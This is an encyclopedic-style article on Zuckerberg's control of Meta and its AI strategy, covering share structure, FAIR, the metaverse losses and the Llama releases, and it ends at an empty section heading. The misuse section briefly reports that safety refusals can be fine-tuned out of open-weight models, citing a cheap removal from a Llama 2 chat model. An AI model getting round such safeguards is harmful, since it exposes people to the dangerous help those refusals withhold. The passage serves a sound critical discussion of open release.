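# Mark Zuckerberg's career and his control of Meta's AI strategy

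## How Zuckerberg founded Facebook and kept control of it

Mark Zuckerberg is an American programmer and businessman who co-founded the social network Facebook in 2004, while he was a student at Harvard. He is now chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder of the company, which has been renamed Meta. Meta had revenue of $200.97 billion in 2025, and about 3.58 billion people used its apps on an average day that December. It also builds AI, and Zuckerberg has the final say over how it does so because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

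A few AI terms come up often in his later career. A large language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Today's chatbots and agents run on such models. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that others can download, run and modify it. Superintelligence is AI that is more capable than humans across most or all fields. Zuckerberg uses "personal superintelligence" to mean superintelligent AI that each person directs towards their own goals. The board named it as the company's vision in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before their annual vote.

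### From Harvard to Palo Alto

In high school, Zuckerberg worked on the Synapse Media Player, a music player that used machine learning (software that picks up patterns from data) to learn a listener's habits. In his second year at Harvard he wrote CourseMatch, which let students choose classes based on what other students had chosen. He then built Facemash, which had visitors pick the better-looking of two students from their photos. The site went up over a weekend, and Harvard had shut it down by Monday morning because its traffic had overwhelmed a network switch and cut students off from the internet. Many students also complained that he had used their photos without permission, and Zuckerberg apologised publicly.

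Zuckerberg started writing a new site in January 2004 and launched it as Thefacebook on 4 February with co-founders Eduardo Saverin, Andrew McCollum, Dustin Moskovitz and Chris Hughes. Moskovitz helped him extend it to Columbia, Stanford, Yale and other universities. Zuckerberg left Harvard during his second year, and the founders moved to Palo Alto, California, where they used a small rented house as their office. That summer he met Peter Thiel, who invested in the company. The group had planned to return to Harvard but stayed in California. They had already turned down several large corporations that wanted to buy the company.

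Zuckerberg kept Facebook independent by refusing to sell it, but raising money from investors could still weaken his control. Shares normally carry votes, so a founder who keeps selling them ends up with a minority of the votes. Zuckerberg also faced people who believed they already owned part of the company.

Six days after the launch, three Harvard seniors, Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss and Divya Narendra, accused Zuckerberg of misleading them into believing he would help build their network, HarvardConnection, while he used their ideas for a competitor. They sued in 2004, a court dismissed the case on a technicality in 2007, and they filed again. In 2008 the two sides signed a settlement that CNNMoney (2011) valued at $65 million, with $20 million in cash and the rest in roughly 1.2 million Facebook shares. The three then tried to get out of the deal, alleging that Facebook had misrepresented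 the value of the shares. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge in April 2011. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski reasoned that the courts might have helped them if they had not already signed away all their claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Winklevoss twins lose Facebook legal challenge, must abide by settlement, court rules* (2011). The judges enforced the settlement, and no court ever decided whether Zuckerberg had taken the idea.

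Saverin sued too, in 2005, alleging that Zuckerberg had illegally spent Saverin's money on personal expenses. They settled out of court on sealed terms. The company affirmed Saverin's title as co-founder, Saverin agreed to stop talking to the press, and Zuckerberg went on running Facebook.

### How the control works

Meta's board of directors can fire its executives, and shareholders elect every director each year. Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors who have the power to fire him.

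Zuckerberg has kept control mainly through two classes of shares, which Facebook introduced in 2009. Class A shares, the kind the public buys, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. The two are nearly the same in other respects, such as dividends. Class B shares become Class A shares when their owner sells them, with exceptions for transfers to family members, to trusts and companies that the family owns, and to some charities. Facebook's *Amendment No. 4 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed for its stock market listing, sets out these terms.

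Zuckerberg's Class B shares carried ten votes each, but other early backers also held Class B shares, so his own stake gave him only 27.9% of the votes in March 2012. Agreements with other shareholders raised his share to 56.5% by giving him an irrevocable proxy, the right to vote their shares as he saw fit. Moskovitz and Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, gave him their votes on every question. The investment firm DST Global kept its vote on very large issues of new stock and on measures that would hurt it more than other holders. DST also promised not to nominate directors of its own.

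Facebook's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 18 May 2012. The company offered 180 million Class A shares, and existing holders offered another 241 million (Facebook, 2012). Zuckerberg would still control about 55.8% of the votes after the sale, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *It Is Finally Here… Facebook Formally Prices Its IPO! (FB)* (2012), which warned that buyers of Class A shares would have almost no real voting power.

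Zuckerberg's control then grew without his buying any shares. When early investors sold, their ten-vote Class B shares became one-vote shares, which left him with a larger part of the remaining Class B shares. The columnist Steven Davidoff predicted this in 2012, according to the Benton Institute's *Zuckerberg Takes Control, You Get $100*. In March 2012, about 1,305 holders had 1.78 billion Class B shares. By April 2026, only 342 million were left and Zuckerberg had 99.8% of them, so he no longer needs anyone's proxy to keep control.

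In 2026, Zuckerberg's 341.8 million Class B shares made up 13.47% of Meta's 2,538.4 million shares.

- His 13.47 shares carry ten votes each, which makes 134.7 votes.
- The other 86.53 shares carry one vote each, which makes 86.53 votes.
- His portion is 134.7 out of 221.23, or 60.9%.

Meta's own figure is 60.8%. The two figures differ because the calculation above assigns only one vote to each of the few Class B shares that other people still hold.

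If a shareholder's ten-vote shares make up a fraction *s* of the company and everyone else has one vote a share, that shareholder has 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. This is a majority when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Governance Intelligence gave the same threshold before the listing for Class B holders as a group. On the 2026 numbers, Zuckerberg could sell around 110 million shares, nearly a third of his stake, and still have a majority of the votes.

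Facebook tried to loosen that limit in 2016. It proposed a third class of stock with no votes and planned to issue it to existing shareholders, as Fortune (2016) reported. Zuckerberg could then have sold the new shares without losing any votes. Ten years later, Meta still had only Class A and Class B shares outstanding.

As a fallback, Meta's board switches automatically to staggered three-year terms if Class B shares ever drop below half of the votes. A new majority could then replace only about a third of the directors at each annual meeting.

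Nasdaq exempts a company from several rules when one holder has most of the votes. Such a "controlled" company does not need a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee, or an independent process for nominating directors. In 2012 Facebook used the last exemption and let the whole board, including Zuckerberg, choose the nominees. Meta has since voluntarily given up that exemption, and a committee of independent directors now recommends the candidates. Eleven of Meta's twelve directors count as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

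This may not restrain Zuckerberg much. Peggy Alford, who chairs that committee, was chief financial officer of his philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, from 2017 to 2019. He also has enough votes to decide the election whatever the committee recommends.

### The vote of May 2026

Shareholders regularly ask Meta to move to one vote per share. In the latest proposal, the pension plan of the investment firm NorthStar Asset Management asked the board to phase out the extra votes within about seven years. It failed at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026, with 1.31 billion votes for and 3.65 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

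Zuckerberg's shares carry 3.42 billion votes, so he presumably cast nearly all of the opposing votes. Meta does not publish results by share class, but the governance blogger corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, estimated how the other shareholders voted by subtracting his votes from the totals. The estimate assumes that he voted every share as the board recommended, which seems safe.

| Question put to shareholders | Support as counted | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
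|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Yearly vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Re-elect John Elkann as a director | 82.7% | 44.6% |

By these numbers, Zuckerberg overrode the other shareholders on three of the ten proposals, all about Meta's governance, and kept one director whom most of them did not support. The two AI proposals would have lost even without his votes. Outside investors seem to want more power over Meta, but in 2026 most of them did not try to use their votes to change what it does with AI. Barchart (2026) reported that Zuckerberg spent part of the same meeting describing four business opportunities in AI.

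Even a majority vote for NorthStar's proposal would not have ended the two-class share system, because the proposal was only a request to the board. Facebook explained in 2012 that, under Delaware law, a change that harms one class of shares can require a separate vote of that class. Zuckerberg holds nearly all of the Class B shares. In practice, his extra votes will last until he gives them up or sells much of his stake.

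### The argument over founder control

Zuckerberg made his own case for keeping control in a letter to investors, which Facebook filed on 1 February 2012. The case is implicit, because *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO* (Zuckerberg, 2012) describes how he meant to run the company and never mentions votes or share classes. He told investors that Facebook existed for a social mission and would earn them the most over the long term by sticking to it. He argued that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. He wanted his staff to make bold decisions even if some turned out wrong, and he quoted a company saying, "The riskiest thing is to take no risks."

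The same reasoning can be used to defend founder control. If shareholders can remove a chief executive after two bad years, he will avoid projects that look bad for two years, including some that would have paid off in ten. In their reply to NorthStar, Meta's directors argued that the share structure lets them and management concentrate on the long term. They added that "various studies" find no harm to performance from such structures, but they did not name any, which makes the claim hard to check.

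NorthStar's case is about accountability. It argued that Zuckerberg's votes, so far out of proportion to his financial stake, had allowed a string of governance failures, and it gave examples:

- a $190 million settlement in November 2025, after shareholders alleged that directors had failed to oversee Zuckerberg and his former deputy Sheryl Sandberg on privacy;
- more than $2 billion in regulatory fines in 2022;
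- a fall in the share price in October 2025 that wiped out $214 billion of market value, when investors took fright at AI spending that they had no power to block.

The list proves less than NorthStar wanted. Companies with one vote per share also pay fines and lose lawsuits, and nobody can say which of these losses a different board would have avoided. A one-day stock market reaction may also be the kind of pressure that Zuckerberg's defenders want him to be free to ignore. The privacy settlement is even slight evidence against NorthStar's case, since it shows that shareholders who cannot outvote him can still take the directors to court.

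But the core of the objection does not depend on the examples. Facebook acknowledged in the risk warnings of its listing papers that Zuckerberg could push through a merger or sale that other shareholders opposed, or block one that they wanted. He must act in good faith for all shareholders as a director and officer, but he may vote his own shares in his own interest. NorthStar also pointed out that the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, recommends ending unequal voting after seven years, which would have been 2019 if counted from Facebook's listing.

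In the letter, Zuckerberg defended moving fast by arguing that Facebook would find errors quickly: it would release small changes, test thousands of versions of the site at once, and keep what worked. That defence is good for a new button or feed, but much weaker for a commitment like his bet on the metaverse, which would take a decade and tens of billions of dollars to judge. No quick test can show that such a commitment is failing, and no other shareholder has the votes to stop it.

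## The AI research lab and the metaverse, 2013 to 2022

After Facebook went public, Zuckerberg began two projects that he expected to take a decade or more. One was a laboratory for basic AI research, which Facebook announced in December 2013. The other was a search for whatever would replace the smartphone as the computer people use most. That search led him to buy the virtual reality company Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014 and to rename Facebook as Meta in 2021.

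### Recruiting Yann LeCun

By 2013 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had become the best way to recognise images. A University of Toronto team used it to win a major image recognition contest in 2012, and Google hired the three researchers a few months later. Facebook had a huge store of photos and posts to train on, and it needed software to predict which ones would interest each user.

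Facebook first called two AI pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, for advice. LeCun was a professor at New York University (NYU) who had developed the convolutional network, a design that became standard for image recognition. He described what followed to the reporter ML Ball. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, asked if he would join. LeCun replied that he was happy at NYU and would not leave New York, and he suggested other people. He told Zuckerberg the same by phone. The two then met in California, where LeCun realized that Zuckerberg wanted an advanced research lab with very ambitious goals. Facebook agreed that LeCun could stay in New York and keep his NYU post part-time. LeCun has since said that he also insisted on open research, meaning that the lab would publish its findings and release its code.

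LeCun announced the lab on 9 December 2013 and gave its long-term goal as "major advances in Artificial Intelligence", according to IT Security Guru (2013). It became known as FAIR (Facebook AI Research). Facebook also partnered with NYU, which *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013) described as a way to use the company's data. The New York office was up the street from LeCun's department, and other teams worked in London and at the California headquarters.

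Zuckerberg had also tried to buy a lab. In 2013, Facebook reportedly held talks with DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build general-purpose AI. The talks ended without a deal, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 after agreeing to set up an ethics board. LeCun was a famous scientist who could attract others, but he had to start from nothing, whereas DeepMind already had a working team with a single goal.

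### A research lab or a product team

Zuckerberg let LeCun's recruits choose their own problems and publish their results instead of assigning them to Facebook's products. This made the lab easier to staff, because many leading researchers were academics who wanted to publish. Outsiders would also check and improve whatever the lab released. Facebook earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving AI research away. But rivals could use the results too, and researchers who choose their own problems may never make anything the company can sell.

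In the end Facebook had both. FAIR did the research, and a separate Applied Machine Learning group built systems for the product teams.

FAIR's most influential release was PyTorch, a free deep learning library that came out in 2017. To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the network's error. PyTorch does this automatically by recording each calculation as an ordinary Python program runs, then working backwards through the record. With Google's rival library, TensorFlow, programmers at first had to lay out the whole calculation before they could run any of it, which made experiments harder to debug. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard in 2020, and Meta handed the project to an independent foundation in 2022.

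PyTorch is probably the best evidence in favor of Zuckerberg's decision to run an open lab. Researchers everywhere learned Facebook's tools and improved them for free, though its competitors gained just as much. FAIR also released fastText, a fast text classifier, in 2016 and a single model that translates between 200 languages in 2022.

Machine learning contributed to Facebook's profits mainly through its products. LeCun had told Ball that software could learn to choose stories for the news feed by treating a click on the "Like" button as its reward. In practice, Facebook's models predicted how likely a user was to like, share or comment on each post. The ranking system multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. Under the 2018 weights, a like was worth 1 point and a substantial comment 30, according to leaked documents reported by the Wall Street Journal. A post with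 a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of such a comment would score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the comment would add more to the score than the like, despite being less likely. Facebook's researchers warned that the ranking system rewarded outrage.

Facebook chooses ads in a similar way. It multiplies an advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, then adds a score for the ad's quality. Leaving quality aside, a $10 bid with a 2% chance of a sale is worth 20 cents and beats a $15 bid with a 1% chance. Better predictions therefore raise revenue without Facebook showing more ads. Advertising still brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2025.

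The results in moderation are harder to judge. Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed in late 2020, its software found 97% before any user complained, up from about 24% three years earlier. But that figure leaves out the hate speech Facebook failed to remove. In 2021 the former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents, including an estimate that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech.

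LeCun ran FAIR until January 2018, when he became chief AI scientist. Jérôme Pesenti, who had worked on IBM's Watson system, took charge of both FAIR and the applied group.

### The 2017 argument with Elon Musk

Zuckerberg expressed his early view of AI danger in a public argument with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI threatened the existence of human civilisation. He argued that governments usually regulate an industry only after it has done harm, and that with AI this would be too late. He wanted an agency to study the field first and then write rules.

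Eight days later, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about this during a live video. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and that it was "pretty irresponsible" to "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He argued that people who wanted to slow AI down were also arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

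Zuckerberg and Musk were mostly talking about different systems. Zuckerberg's examples were narrow tools, while Musk was worried about machines more capable than people. The benefits of narrow tools are a good reason not to ban them, but they don't answer Musk's point that rules might come too late. Zuckerberg's position was easier to defend if machines more capable than people were far off, as LeCun had told Ball in 2013, but Zuckerberg is now trying to build them.

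### The bet on the metaverse

Zuckerberg renamed the company on 28 October 2021 and explained why in a founder's letter. He expected an "embodied internet", which he called the metaverse, to succeed the mobile internet. People would enter it through virtual reality headsets, which replace the wearer's view, or augmented reality glasses, which add images to it. Users would feel present with others instead of looking at them on a screen. He hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade.

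In the letter, Zuckerberg also gave a business reason. Apple and Google control the software on nearly all smartphones, so they set the rules and fees for Facebook's apps. He wrote that living under other companies' rules had shaped his view of the industry. In a recent example, Apple had begun requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022. Facebook had tried to get around the problem in 2013 with software that took over the home screen of Android phones, but few people wanted it. Zuckerberg's alternative to accepting Apple's terms was to try to own the next platform.

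Critics pointed out that the new name came within weeks of Haugen's leaks and drew attention away from them. A more lasting objection is that Zuckerberg had shown why Meta needed a new platform, but not that people wanted the metaverse. Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in October 2022, according to the Wall Street Journal.

### What Reality Labs has lost

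Reality Labs is the Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses. Meta began reporting the division's results separately at the end of 2021 to show how much it was investing there, according to CoinDesk's *Meta Reports Loss of $10.2B on Augmented/Virtual Reality Operations in 2021* (2022). The first figures went back to 2019. The table compares Reality Labs' operating loss each year with the operating profit of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's other apps.

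| Year | Reality Labs operating loss | Loss as a share of the apps' profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5 billion | 16% |
| 2020 | $6.6 billion | 17% |
| 2021 | $10.2 billion | 18% |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion | 32% |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | 19% |
| 2026, January to September | $12.8 billion | 19% |

The total is about $100.9 billion. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure, nearly $88 billion by mid-2026, which matches a count that starts in late 2020. The division's sales have not grown to match its spending. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $2.3 billion in 2021 and $2.2 billion in 2025.

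The last column helps to explain why investors revolted in 2022. Reality Labs lost more in every later year, but in 2022 the apps' profit was also falling, and the division's losses equalled almost a third of it (Meta, 2024). When Meta published the losses that February, its shares fell by more than 20% (SlashGear). Reality Labs was only part of the reason, as Meta had also reported its first fall in daily Facebook users and warned about Apple's new rules. The shares lost 64% over 2022.

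Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm Altimeter owned Meta shares, put the objections in an open letter that October. He called an investment of more than $100 billion in an unknown future "super-sized and terrifying". He asked Zuckerberg to cap metaverse spending at $5 billion a year and to cut staff costs by a fifth. He could not force these changes because Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes. Meta has since moved to protect that majority. In October 2026 it announced a class of non-voting shares like the one it had proposed in 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

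Two days after Gerstner's letter, Zuckerberg replied on an earnings call that patient investors would be rewarded. In November he laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of the staff, but kept the metaverse budget. "Our priorities haven't changed since last year," he said the following February (Fortune, 2023). The shares nearly tripled in 2023, but this is little evidence in favour of the metaverse, since Reality Labs lost even more that year and the profits came from advertising and lower costs elsewhere. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, an analyst's note on later results, called the division a "scarring" misallocation of capital that had made investors doubt Meta's AI spending too.

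### What is left of the metaverse

Zuckerberg now gives AI priority over virtual reality. In January 2026 Meta laid off about 10% of Reality Labs' staff and closed three virtual reality studios, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*. The division had roughly 15,000 employees, according to Fortune (2026). Meta has not announced a successor to its Quest headsets. Its next virtual reality device, due in spring 2027 for $1,299.99, is a pair of glasses that weighs about 100 grams and connects by cable to a separate computer.

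Smart glasses are the main product to survive from Meta's metaverse effort. Meta has sold them with the maker of Ray-Ban since 2021, and wearers can take photos, make calls, translate text and talk to an AI assistant. Zuckerberg has said that Muse, Meta's current family of AI models, will be central to its plans for wearable devices. People have used the cameras in smart glasses to film women and girls without their consent. In September 2026 Meta showed a version with no camera.

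Reality Labs' revenue fell 6% to $443 million in the third quarter of 2026 because Quest sales dropped by more than sales of glasses grew (Output Lag, *Meta Quest headset sales are down*, 2026). The division lost $4.13 billion that quarter, in addition to the $8.65 billion loss that Meta (2026) reported for the first half of the year. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

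Zuckerberg still thinks that virtual reality will lead to everyday glasses that mix digital images with the real world, but he told investors in October 2026 that Meta would "focus on delivering personal super intelligence first", as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*.

### Meta's AI in late 2022

In 2022, Zuckerberg gave the metaverse priority over AI. Pesenti left that June, and Meta split up his organisation. The applied teams went to the product groups, and FAIR became part of Reality Labs. FAIR's leader was now Joëlle Pineau, a McGill University professor who had run its Montreal lab since 2017.

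FAIR's research was still strong. In November 2022 the lab published Cicero, a system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in conversation. Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents over 40 online games. FAIR had also trained a large language model with 175 billion parameters, the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta used it in BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released as a research demo in August 2022.

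Meta released another demo on 15 November: Galactica, a large language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks. Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific text. Users soon got it to produce racist passages and confidently worded articles about things that did not exist. Meta took the demo down after three days, and LeCun complained that people had been "casually misusing it".

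OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Like Galactica, it made things up, but it had a million users within five days. Meta had the researchers and a comparable model, but no chatbot product and no team assigned to build one. LeCun suggested in January 2023 that Meta and Google both had a lot to lose by releasing systems that invent facts, and Galactica's reception supports this view. Meta's focus on the metaverse probably slowed its response, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google had no comparable distraction and had not released a rival to ChatGPT either.

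## The GenAI group and the Llama models, 2023 to 2025

ChatGPT came out three weeks after Zuckerberg began the largest layoffs in Meta's history. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees*, Zuckerberg (2022) explained that he had raised spending because he expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. "I got this wrong," he wrote. Bove (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘year of efficiency’ now means another 10,000 layoffs* that he cut another 10,000 jobs and closed 5,000 vacancies in March 2023. The two rounds eliminated about 21,000 jobs, nearly a quarter of Meta's September 2022 workforce of 87,000.

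Zuckerberg told staff in March 2023 that AI was now Meta's "single largest investment", according to CNN (2023). Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had said in February that "basically all" of Meta's AI computing capacity went to ads, feeds and short videos, so little of the investment was going to chatbots yet.

Meta was also short of the right hardware. Until 2022 it ran most of its AI on ordinary processors, which are much slower at this work than graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. It then cancelled a large rollout of its own chip and ordered billions of dollars' worth of GPUs from Nvidia. The new machines needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity, so Meta had to redesign its data centres, according to Cyprus Mail (2023).

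### A product group for generative AI

On 27 February 2023 Zuckerberg announced a "top-level product group" for generative AI, which produces text, images or video. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020, led this GenAI group and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Meta wanted its researchers' models to reach products like Instagram sooner, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023).

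A single group under Cox could build one model for all the apps, and Cox had the authority to get the apps to use it. Zuckerberg could instead have left this job to FAIR or to the teams behind each app. FAIR had the expertise, but according to *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*, its computing power often went to researchers' pet projects. The app teams might each have trained similar models.

Barinka (2023) reported in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* that the GenAI group started with dozens of people from teams across the company. It soon had hundreds, and Meta moved hardware from research to the group, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. The group also took over Llama, a family of large language models that FAIR researchers had created. FAIR kept the longer-term research.

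The two organisations now had to share scarce chips. Pineau, FAIR's leader, admitted to "some tension" between the Llama team and others over computing power, according to Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*. A news report quoted on Slashdot said that Llama's developers had already fought over chips with another Meta team, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned, and that many of the Llama developers quit. By May 2025, only three of the 14 people credited on the first Llama paper still worked at Meta (The American Bazaar).

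### Llama 1 and Llama 2

Meta published the weights of every main Llama release, but its terms changed over time.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Research only |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Commercial use allowed, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | Much the same as Llama 2 |
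| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Developers may also use its output to train other models |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | As Llama 3.1, but with no rights for people or companies based in the European Union |

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models meant to be cheap to run. Earlier researchers had worked out the best model size for a fixed training budget. Their rule was to train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). But a company also pays to run the model for every user, so a smaller model trained for longer can be cheaper overall. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

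The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model could run on a single GPU and beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. The 65-billion-parameter model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 GPUs. It was competitive with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM but did slightly worse on a broad test of academic knowledge.

Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and prohibited commercial use, a restriction that *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) describes. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Programmers soon had the smaller models running on laptops. In June, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg asking how Meta had assessed the risks before the release.

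After the leak, the research-only licence mainly restricted companies that chose to comply with it. Meta dropped that restriction with Llama 2. Kahn (2024) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* that Llama 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, but developers liked it because it was cheaper and easier to customise. Meta also used Llama 2 to build the Meta AI assistant, which it launched in September 2023 along with chatbots with celebrities' faces. It dropped those chatbots within a year.

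### The general intelligence goal and Llama 3

On 18 January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build general intelligence, "open source it responsibly" and make it widely available (Silicon Republic, *Meta focuses research efforts on ‘general intelligence’ AI*, 2024). General intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single AI system that can do most of the cognitive tasks a person can. Zuckerberg argued that even Meta's products would need general intelligence, because a good assistant has to reason, plan, write code and remember.

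Zuckerberg promised that Meta would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs by the end of the year, and computing power equal to 600,000 H100s counting its other chips. He also brought FAIR and the GenAI group closer together, though they remained separate organisations.

The announcement was partly a recruiting pitch. Zuckerberg told The Verge that many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems. Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI until 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble". Kahn read the new goal and the chip numbers as a message to researchers that Meta had changed its position.

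Llama 3 followed in April and the much larger Llama 3.1 in July. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train the 405-billion-parameter version, less than 5% of the number Zuckerberg had promised. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares it with the best closed models of the time:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
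| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

Meta had nearly caught up, at least on tests like these. By March 2025 it counted a billion downloads of Llama models, but one developer can download many versions, so this is not a count of users.

### Zuckerberg's case for open release

Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. DailyAI's *Zuckerberg says Meta is joining the race to build AGI* (2024) noted that OpenAI and Google were keeping the weights of their leading models secret and raising safety concerns about open release. A company can charge for access to a closed model and cut off people who abuse it, but Zuckerberg thought Meta would gain more by giving its models away.

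Zuckerberg made Llama open partly for the same reason he pursued the metaverse. After years under Apple's rules, he didn't want competitors to have that kind of power over Meta's AI. A good closed model of Meta's own would also have prevented that, but he argued that Llama needed an ecosystem of outside tools, chips and services to stay competitive, and that this would develop only if the model was open. He cited Linux, a free operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix sold by large companies. Meta could afford to release Llama openly because, unlike OpenAI, it did not make its money by selling access to models.

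He also argued that developers needed open models. They could train Llama further on their own data, run it without sending private information to another company, and keep using a version they liked even if the supplier changed its prices or rules. Zuckerberg said Llama 3.1 405B cost about half as much to run as GPT-4o.

On safety, Zuckerberg treated accidents and deliberate misuse separately. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because many outsiders could look for faults in them. He thought large institutions with open models and more computing power could restrain criminals who misused them. Hostile states were a harder case, but he believed they would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep the models from smaller companies and universities.

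According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), sceptics had the simpler explanation that Meta had started late and wanted to weaken its rivals by giving away what they sold. This is compatible with most of the letter, but it suggests that Meta might become less open if it took the lead or began to sell its models.

### Misuse, irreversibility and the licence

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away. In 2023 a team from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, did this to a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

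Open release is also irreversible. Meta took down the Galactica demo after three days, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. This weakens the argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. When researchers find a dangerous flaw in an open model, Meta can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw can keep using the old one.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama 1 model for intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and that a single outdated model hardly mattered given how much China was spending on its own AI. That is a reasonable answer about the damage in this case, but the episode also shows how little Meta can do to enforce its terms.

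Zuckerberg generally answered concerns about misuse by saying that a model should be judged by whether it helps people do more harm than they could with a search engine. The models of 2024 probably didn't help much, but more capable ones might. In January 2024, he had said that Meta might release AGI openly for as long as that was "the safe and responsible thing to do" (Beebom), which left Meta free to keep a more capable model closed. Meta did so with Muse Spark, its first model of 2026, when it launched in April. It released the weights of the smaller Glimmer models, which learned from Muse Spark, in August (Fortune (2026)), and those of a version of Muse Spark itself in October.

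Other critics objected to the term "open source"; "open weights" describes what Meta released more accurately. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not allow a licence to exclude particular users or uses, and Llama's licence excludes some of each. In October 2024 the Initiative published a definition for AI that also requires developers to describe their training data in detail, which Meta had not done. Meta replied that there was no single definition of open source AI and that older ones did not fit current models.

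### The disappointment of Llama 4

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering. R1's licence had far fewer restrictions than Llama's. Meta therefore had a strong competitor among open models when, that April, it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick.

Both models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses just 17 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Scout has 109 billion parameters, and Meta advertised that it could take in 10 million tokens at once. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a model with about 2 trillion parameters that was still in training. On several tests, an early version beat GPT-4.5 but lost to R1 and other reasoning models, according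 to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

Goldman (2025) wrote in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that many people considered Llama 4 a flop. Early testers found that the models did poorly with long texts, supposedly one of their strengths (The Decoder, 2025). Some people accused Meta of training the models on the questions used to test them. Al-Dahle said this was "simply not true" and blamed the uneven quality on other companies' services needing a few days to get the new models working properly (VentureBeat).

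### The leaderboard dispute

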